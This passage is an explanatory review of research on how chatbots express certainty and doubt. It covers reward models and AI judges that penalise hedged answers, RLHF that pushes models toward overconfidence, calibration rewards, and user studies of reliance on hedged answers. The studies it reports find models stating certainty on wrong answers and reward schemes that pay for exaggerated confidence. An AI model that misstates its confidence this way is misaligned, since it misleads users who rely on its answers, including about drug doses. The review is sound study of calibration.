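To test how often chatbots express doubt, researchers first gave nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice exam questions under 49 different prompts. With the most basic prompt, only about 5% of answers contained an epistemic marker, a phrase that expresses certainty or doubt. Across the other 48 prompts, most of which asked for markers, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and answers that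 expressed doubt 32%, while blind guessing would have scored 25%. The markers were therefore informative, but answers that expressed certainty were still wrong nearly half the time.

### What the raters chose

To find out where this confidence came from, Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Each dataset consists of pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected.

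| Texts containing… | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Strengtheners and weakeners were both slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters didn't favour strengtheners. In direct comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters disliked doubt more than they liked certainty.

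These preferences are small. Raters chose about 47 of every 100 texts with a weakener and rejected the other 53. As with the Chatbot Arena votes, the counts can't show that raters rejected these texts because of the hedge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hosking and others in which raters were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. Confident answers with errors could therefore win comparisons even if raters didn't mind expressions of doubt.

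### From a small preference to a large penalty

The researchers next gave the reward model questions about capital cities, with replies that used 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with phrases expressing certainty scored 0.82, and replies with phrases expressing uncertainty scored −1.86.

Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

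1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A 53-to-47 split corresponds to a difference of 0.12 points. The difference between plain statements and weakeners was 5.89, equivalent to a rater picking the plain statement more than 99% of the time. By this measure, the reward model's penalty for doubt was far larger than any preference in the raters' choices. But the short replies were unlike many of the texts the model was trained on, so the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much.

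The chatbots changed as one would expect from these scores. The base version of GPT-3 and a version tuned on examples of good answers both used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base models and finished chatbots differed in the same way, although the chatbots had been tuned on examples as well as trained with RLHF.

### A game of trust

Zhou and colleagues then studied users with a trivia game in which an AI called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time, both when the answer opened with a strengthener such as "I'm certain" and when it was a plain statement. When it opened with a weakener, they chose to look the answer up about 90%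 of the time.

Three more versions, with 25 new players each, lasted 50 rounds and showed full answers. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead earned nothing. Players got feedback after each round. In the calibrated version, Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, and players made the right decision 97% of the time. In the other two versions, five of Marvin's first 20 answers broke this rule, but the last 30 followed it.

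| Marvin's early fault | Right decisions early on | Right decisions later |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (strengtheners on wrong answers) | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfidence (weakeners on right answers) | 66% | 98% |

Early underconfidence hurt players more at the time, but they recovered completely, whereas early overconfidence still hurt them after Marvin had become perfectly reliable. They also relied on more of the answers with weakeners (9%, compared with 3% in the first version), even though all of those answers were wrong.

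The researchers say that players relied too heavily on the overconfident Marvin, because they accepted 81% of its early strengtheners when only 66% of those answers were right. Under the game's rules, though, relying on an answer helps a player on average whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, so a player who couldn't tell which strengthened answers were wrong should have accepted all of them. The lasting harm is better evidence of a problem, but the groups were small, all the players lived in the United States, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying.

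### Higher scores for higher confidence

Reward models can also give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in the rating, reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating above the other, even if the answer was the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer a high one, they scored the worse answer higher much more often than they had without ratings.

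Leng and colleagues also compared chatbots just before and after training on raters' preferences. On common-sense questions, the chatbots' ratings of their own confidence were spread across the scale before this training and clustered near the top afterwards. The chatbots had already learned from examples of good answers before the preference training, so this comparison isolates its effect better than the one with Llama 2.

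### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one from OpenAssistant and the model that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. They measured accuracy as how often each model scored a right answer above a wrong one, then measured it again after adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer. The table shows how far accuracy fell, averaged over four sets of questions, before and after a correction.

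| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. The old OpenAssistant model lost the least, but it was so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones that it had little accuracy to lose. Skywork Llama 8B, which led the ranking, scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one on only 46% of a broad set of exam questions. When both answers were wrong, it almost always scored the plain one higher, although a hedge would at least have warned the user.

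All five reward models are open and have at most about 8 billion parameters, so they may not be typical of those that large companies use privately. Fein and colleagues also didn't train chatbots with them, so the study doesn't show how much of the bias a chatbot would pick up.

### Do AI judges mark down hedges?

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, both to grade tests and to supply rewards in training. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five of them a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer to mark. The researchers added markers to the chatbot's answers without changing the facts. For 844 right answers by GPT-4, the judges marked these percentages as correct:

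| Judge | Plain | With a strengthener | With a weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

The markers hardly affected human judges' accuracy, which was 87.3% for plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for weakened ones. These judges were given the right answer, so the result is consistent with the evidence that raters dislike doubt. Raters who can't check an answer have more reason to judge it by how confident it sounds.

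The researchers also had Llama 3 70B compare answers from a stronger GPT model with answers from a weaker one. It chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedging phrases to those answers. A developer who relied on these comparisons could have rejected the better model because it hedged.

More recent judges have similar faults. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues (not the team behind the trivia game) tested 18 judges for 12 biases, including a preference for assertive wording. They found that bias was still widespread. The effect of assertive wording can depend heavily on the judge's prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline prompt, but by no more than 2 points under the most resistant prompt.

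### Correcting the reward model

The correction in Fein and colleagues' table changes how a finished reward model scores answers:

1. The researchers give the reward model many answers in two versions, one plain and one hedged, and record its internal activations (the numbers it computes just before the score).
2. They subtract the average activations for plain answers from the average for hedged ones. The result is a direction that represents hedging.
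3. When the model scores a new answer, they remove the part of its activations that lies along this direction.

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging right answers and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. Hedges still affected the corrected models' scores, in a way close to what a developer would want. On the exam questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored the plain version of a right answer higher than the hedged one 65% of the time when it could identify that answer unaided, but only 34% of the time when it couldn't.

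Leng and colleagues offer two other corrections, one of which is to retrain the reward model. They take each pair of answers in the raters' data and make two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating. The reward model then learns to prefer the high rating on the better answer and the low rating on the worse one. With Llama 3 8B, this reduced calibration error on school maths problems by 6.4 points compared with ordinary RLHF, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Asking for ratings during training but keeping the old reward model didn't work as well, which suggests the reward model's bias was part of the problem.

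The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. The researchers remove the confidence rating from an answer, score what is left, and compare this score r with a running average a of recent scores. If the chatbot's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was s, the adjusted reward is

r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

High confidence raises the score of a good answer and lowers the score of a bad one. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 gets 4.6 if the chatbot said it was 90% sure, but only 1.8 if it said 20%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%.

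But the adjustment rises or falls in a straight line as stated confidence increases. A chatbot therefore does best by claiming 100% when its answer can be expected to beat the average, and 0% when it can be expected to fall short. This rewards exaggeration, as the linear score in the first section does. It can discourage confidence in bad answers without teaching a chatbot to say "70%" when it has a 70% chance of being right.

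Neither method requires anyone to know the right answers, so both suit open-ended requests. But "better" means only that raters preferred the answer. If they missed a confident error, training teaches the model to make that error confidently.

Correcting one bias can also create another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing biases one at a time shifts the pressure of training onto other biases. Fein and colleagues found a possible example in reward models whose developers had tried to stop them favouring long answers. AllenAI's model picked the right answer to maths problems 81% of the time when that answer was concise, but only 56% when it was wordy.

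### Paying for honest confidence

For questions with known answers, developers can reward calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence with each answer. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever their stated confidence. The researchers subtracted the Brier penalty from that reward. A right answer at 100% confidence then scores 1, a wrong answer at 100% scores −1, and any answer at 0% scores 0.

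Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence c. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², as in the first section, so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²
= p² − (c − p)²

The second term is the penalty for misreporting confidence, and it is zero when c equals p. An honest model's expected score is therefore p². Because p² rises with p, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so the score rewards both accuracy and honesty. If the model has an 80% chance of being right about a drug dose, its expected score is 0.64 if it says "80%" and 0.60 if it claims certainty. If it chose an alternative with a 20% chance of being right, its expected score would be only 0.04, even if it reported that chance honestly.

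The reward needs its correctness part because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. If developers used a logarithmic penalty instead, that strategy could still score best even with the correctness part included. A model that accurately reports a 50% chance of being right could expect a score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the absurd answer would score 0.

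Unlike rewards for abstaining, the reward doesn't discourage guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right still earns an average reward slightly above zero if the model labels it "5%".

### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a small open base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on maths questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They sometimes removed the paragraphs the model needed. The last two rows of the table show how the models trained on HotpotQA did on six other sets of questions.

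| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar questions | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar questions | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

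Calibration and discrimination both improved, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers took the model trained for correctness alone and told it to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and users ask about all kinds of topics. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

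The method also needs questions with known answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises this problem for calibration penalties in general, since open-ended requests usually have no answer key. The penalty it suggests is the unsquared gap between confidence and result, which would reward exaggeration, as the linear score does.

### Does later work confirm the gains?

Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC*, training three models on maths. Each cell shows the result with the correctness reward, then with the Brier penalty.

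| Model | Accuracy on maths | ECE on maths | ECE on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Llama 8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.28 |

Calibration improved every time, but Llama lost more than seven points of accuracy. In theory, the penalty shouldn't give a model a reason to choose a less accurate answer, but a model may not find the best policy in training. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests that one possible cause is that the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. At a stated confidence c, the reward for a right answer is 2c higher than for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward, so the model may learn less from its rare successes on hard questions.

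Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model loses points for any gap between this confidence and its confidence in the answer. If the answer is wrong, it loses points for confidence in the reasoning. With this method, Llama's accuracy recovered to 56.7%, and its error on unfamiliar questions fell to 0.19. But the extra penalties slightly reward understating confidence. If both had a weight of 0.5, a model with an even chance of being right would score best by stating about 44%. This may help offset overconfidence, but under the simpler reward a model scores best by stating its actual chance of being right.

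Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier penalty and found that calibration improved but discrimination didn't. Lee and Lee had trained the same model on different questions and seen discrimination improve. In Wang and colleagues' test, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

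They attribute this to the model's habits before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and it pushes the model towards a given confidence in proportion to how often the model already states it. A model that nearly always states "95%" will rarely produce "40%", so training will rarely reinforce the lower number even where it would get a higher reward. The model can still improve its average calibration by moving between a few high values, much as System A was calibrated even though its confidence didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

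*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an even clearer failure. Over 437 training steps with a similar reward, Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had made little effort to tune the method, so the result shows only that it doesn't work automatically.

Wang and colleagues propose teaching the model to express a wider range of confidence before reinforcement learning. They draw 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the share that were right and its own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target is 60%, which matches the model's accuracy on that question. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target, but learns the reasoning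 only from right answers. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and discrimination for all five methods they tried, with similar accuracy.

These experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and trained them to state their confidence as numbers. A chatbot would still have to turn those numbers into words that users understand. If its developer then ran RLHF with a reward model that penalises hedges, the chatbot could learn to stop expressing doubt.

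## What stated doubt does to users' trust and judgement

Even if a chatbot expressed doubt about exactly the answers that warranted it, this would help only if users responded sensibly. Researchers who study this distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour such as acting on an answer. Trust is an attitude that includes users' beliefs about a chatbot's ability and honesty and their willingness to use it. Someone in a hurry can copy a chatbot's answer despite distrusting it.

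Overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Ideally, users would accept the right answers and check the wrong ones. As with Systems A and B in the first section, checking the same number of answers can catch many errors or few, depending on which ones users check. A hedge that lowers trust or reliance therefore succeeds only if it falls on the answers that need checking.

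### What models know and what people think they know

Users can do this only if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell them apart from a model's wording alone. Participants in the United States saw each question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions.

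In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's estimates had AUROCs of only about 0.6, not much better than chance. People's estimates were also less well calibrated, mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. On the exam questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

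The researchers had chosen questions that gave a fairly even spread of internal confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. In everyday use, models would probably get more answers right, so the same generous estimates would be closer to the truth.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The more certain the phrase, the more likely people thought the answer was to be right, and the effect was strong.

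People were also more confident in answers with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than in answers with short ones of 24 to 34 words. They were least confident when they saw only the answer and the phrase. But longer explanations didn't help them find the errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A developer who makes a chatbot explain itself at length so that users will notice its mistakes may only make those mistakes more convincing.

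Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where it did, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In those ratings, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the default explanations. But this was a simulation. The participants had seen hedges added regardless of the model's confidence, so none of them had used a chatbot whose hedges reliably reflected its confidence. People who did might learn to pay more attention to them.

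The participants also had to answer the exam questions themselves, and the matched wording didn't help them with this. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. Matched wording showed them which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find better ones.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

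In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants also saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional "AI System A". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight were right.

One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers without hedges. The other two groups saw hedges on half of the answers. One saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

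| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

The group that saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than the group that saw none, and got more answers right. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges showed differences in the same direction, but these were small enough to be due to chance.

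Random hedges improved people's answers, probably because they made people rely less on an AI that was wrong half the time. Searching the internet worked better than believing the AI. The last row of the table shows that about 93% of answers in the group without AI drew on the person's own internet search, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges got only 33% of the questions right, compared with 65% for people without AI.

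Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Impersonal hedges also seem to have had the larger effect when hedged answers are compared with unhedged ones within each group. This table shows how often people were right, first for answers without a hedge and then for answers with one.

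| Type of hedge | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, including the answers without hedges. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources.

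Hedging didn't change how people rated the system's ability and honesty, though. These ratings were between 3.86 and 4.00 out of 5 in all three groups that used the system. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have missed the change in behaviour.

The second table also gives a rough idea of when a hedge does more good than harm. A first-person hedge cost people 3.0 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 when it was wrong. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the hedge helps on average when

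8.4(1 − p) > 3.0p

which means when p is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives 57%. The underlying estimates are imprecise, and a person who could search less easily would gain less from a hedge. But they suggest that the same hedges would have made people less accurate if the AI had been right 95% of the time.

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for product designers, bases its recommendation of first-person hedges on Kim and colleagues' study. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that…", a wording the study didn't test.

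### Hedges in other languages

People may also react differently to hedges in different languages. Japanese speakers, for instance, routinely hedge more than English speakers, so a Japanese "I think" may convey less doubt than an English one.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first asked three models thousands of exam questions in five languages, with instructions to include an epistemic marker in every answer. The models partly followed each language's habits. For GPT-4o, 59% of the markers in Japanese were weakeners, while 80% of those in Mandarin were strengtheners.

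The researchers then recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Each person saw trivia questions in both languages, along with the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Because everyone was tested in both languages, differences between the languages can't be due to differences between the people. French and German speakers treated hedges in those languages much as they did in English. Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English when the answers contained any kind of marker, including weakeners.

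To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on an answer with a strengthener by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used one:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on the answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

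The risk is highest in Japanese, nearly 1.6 times the English figure. But this measure counts only reliance on wrong answers. GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time when it used a strengthener in Japanese, so relying on it was usually sensible. By the same multiplication, people would accept right answers 67% of the time in Japanese and 59% of the time in English. The measure also leaves out how often strengtheners occur, and GPT-4o used them in at most 41% of its Japanese answers.

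The result for weakeners is more worrying, because a developer who tested them only on English speakers could overestimate how much checking they prompt in Japanese.

### Doubt about the whole answer or its parts

A long answer can contain some claims that are nearly certain and others that are guesses, so attaching doubt to the doubtful parts seems better than hedging everything. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' study, again with an AI that was right on four. One group saw no uncertainty. The other three saw it in different forms:

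- **Whole answer:** a bar showing one percentage for the entire answer.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each.
- **Words:** red highlighting on each word, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a link | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
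| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | no clear change | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | no clear change | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. Highlighting words made them agree with the AI more often, perhaps because an answer with a few red words looks as if someone has checked the rest. Word probabilities are a poor guide to errors, since a word may have a low probability only because its synonyms would fit too.

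People who saw a diagram of the reasoning steps clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. One said the AI had already summarised "all key information". They seem to have treated the diagram as a check on the answer, though the same model produced both. They were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty.

The researchers compared three displays with the plain answers on about ten measures. With some thirty comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance. They found six significant results, so the displays probably had some effect, but any single result could be due to chance. Besides dividing the answer more or less finely, the displays looked different, and the percentages and the highlighting came from different ways of estimating uncertainty. The study therefore can't show that word-by-word doubt is a bad idea in general.

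### A confidence label on a single answer

The largest of these experiments, *When Should I Trust This?*, found some of the smallest effects. Greta Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a conversation in which a user asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates, or what dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol to take. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

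Some people saw only the answer, and some saw icons for its sources. The rest also saw a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". They rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

People gave answers with a sign of high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and answers with a sign of low confidence 3.62. The difference is about a sixth of the typical spread between people's ratings. On average, people rated even the low-confidence answers as more accurate than not.

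People were hardly better at noticing real errors. Right answers scored 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a gap of 0.15, and a high-confidence label raised ratings by about as much. In a real chatbot, a misleading label could therefore cancel out whatever people had noticed for themselves.

The type of sign made a small difference to people's trust at first, but this difference disappeared once they knew whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. For right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence signs and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Part of this difference may arise because people who saw a high-confidence sign trusted the chatbot more to begin with, so they had more trust to lose.

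The result still fits the researchers' interviews, in which people said a confident mistake would be much worse than an unnecessary warning. One said he would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. It also fits research on human advisers, in which confident people lost more credibility when they were wrong.

The eight people interviewed, all under 30, mostly preferred percentages to labels, but they also disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. If an answer makes 20 claims, someone who takes "85%" as the accurate share will expect three of them to be wrong, and may look for them. Someone who takes it as the chance that the whole answer is right will expect most answers marked "85%" to have no errors.

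In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users for the same paper, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. But the most common way they checked an answer was to look it up online, and asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Users also have to decide whether they know enough to answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could decline to answer any of the difficult questions they were given. Some participants had access to an AI whose advice was wrong.

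People almost stopped saying "I don't know" when they had access to the AI, whether they had to ask for its advice or it simply appeared. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The paper says confidence nearly doubled, which is a smaller rise than the press figures show, so those figures may come from just one of the experiments.

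The researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong because right answers would have hidden the effect they were looking for. People who get the right answer from an AI have a good reason to stop saying "I don't know". The wrong advice in this study gave people only the impression of knowledge. According to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*, the questions concerned visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and AI models usually get such questions wrong.

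This choice means that the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use. Most chatbot answers to everyday questions are right, and someone with access to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time should answer far more questions than someone without it. The participants' real mistake was being 76% sure of answers that were seldom right, rather than deciding to answer. By the formula for the correctness threshold, someone that sure should answer unless the penalty for a mistake is more than about three times the reward for a right answer.

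When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately, and said "I don't know" more often. The Next Web's claim that money "barely helped" understates this effect, but these participants still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

These comparisons are between people with AI advice and people without it, so they don't show how much a hedge would have helped. But a hedge might be needed, because participants could have declined to answer at any time, and the AI's fluent answers seem to have stopped them from feeling that they should.

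### Why some effects are large and others small

The measured effects of stated doubt range from enormous to barely detectable:

| Study | What people saw | What they did | Effect of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The opening words of an answer | Chose to rely on it or look it up later | 96% relied on "I am certain it's", 4% on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" |
| Kim and colleagues | Full answers with links, half of them hedged | Answered the question, with the internet available | Agreement 6 to 14 points lower for hedged answers |
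| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Full answers with an uncertainty display | Answered the question, with the internet available | Agreement between 2 points lower and 6 points higher |
| *When Should I Trust This?* | One screenshot | Rated its accuracy | 3.62 instead of 3.77 out of 5 |

One reason is that some participants had more information than others. Players of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game saw only the marker, so it was bound to decide their choice, while Kim and colleagues' participants could also read a fluent answer and a list of sources. Checking was also easier in the game, where players only had to choose the option to look an answer up later. In the medical studies, people had to do the search, and some who doubted an answer may have accepted it anyway.

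How much a hedge changes what people do also depends on the task. Suppose people look an answer up whenever they think it is less than 70% likely to be right. A hedge that lowers their estimate from 75% to 65% will make them look it up, though the change would barely show on a five-point scale. A hedge that lowers it from 95% to 75% reduces their estimate by twice as much but doesn't change what they do. The size of a difference in ratings, whether small or large, therefore doesn't prove how much a label would affect decisions.

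Seeing both hedged and unhedged answers probably also helps. Kim and colleagues' participants saw both, so they could notice that the system was less sure of some answers than others, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer each. Some of the hedges were also hard to take seriously. The low-confidence physics answer, for example, suggested that there might be "disagreement in the math world" about how to calculate acceleration.

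The two medical studies are the hardest to reconcile, because their questions and procedures were similar. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who saw first-person hedges answered about nine points more accurately than people who saw none, while the later study's percentage bar for a whole answer did not help. The wording may explain this, since a reader can overlook a bar more easily than an answer that begins "I'm not sure". The participants also differed. Without any display of uncertainty, they agreed with the AI 81% of the time in the earlier study and 67% in the later one, so the later study had less overreliance for a display to reduce. Nearly everyone in the later study had a degree, and many said they already knew that AI makes mistakes. It also had 48 people in each group, about half as many as the earlier study, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

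Feedback can make stated confidence matter less or more. When Warren and colleagues told people whether the answer they were rating was right, the confidence label no longer affected their ratings. Zhou and colleagues' players also learned whether each answer was right, but they then had to judge the next one, and a few confident mistakes early on made them worse at using the confidence markers later. So the label's lack of effect in the screenshot experiment doesn't mean that misleading labels are harmless to people who use the same chatbot every day.

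The effect of stakes is harder to assess because no participant was deciding about their own health. The penalties in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments made people more cautious. The medical answers in the screenshots got lower ratings than the gardening and physics answers, whatever the label. Someone about to take a drug might take a hedge more seriously than a paid volunteer does, or might already be so wary that the hedge makes little difference.

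Finally, the studies differed in how well hedges indicated whether an answer was right. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, so theirs gave no indication. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of hedging every wrong answer and no right ones. If people had reacted to hedged and unhedged answers as they did in the study, they would have got about 72% of the questions right with first-person hedges, compared with 69% under random placement. With impersonal hedges, they would have got 71% right, compared with 65%. The gains are modest because people still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers. But people may react more strongly once they learn that hedges are reliable, as the nearly perfect decisions in the calibrated version of the trivia game suggest.

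## Deciding when and how to show doubt

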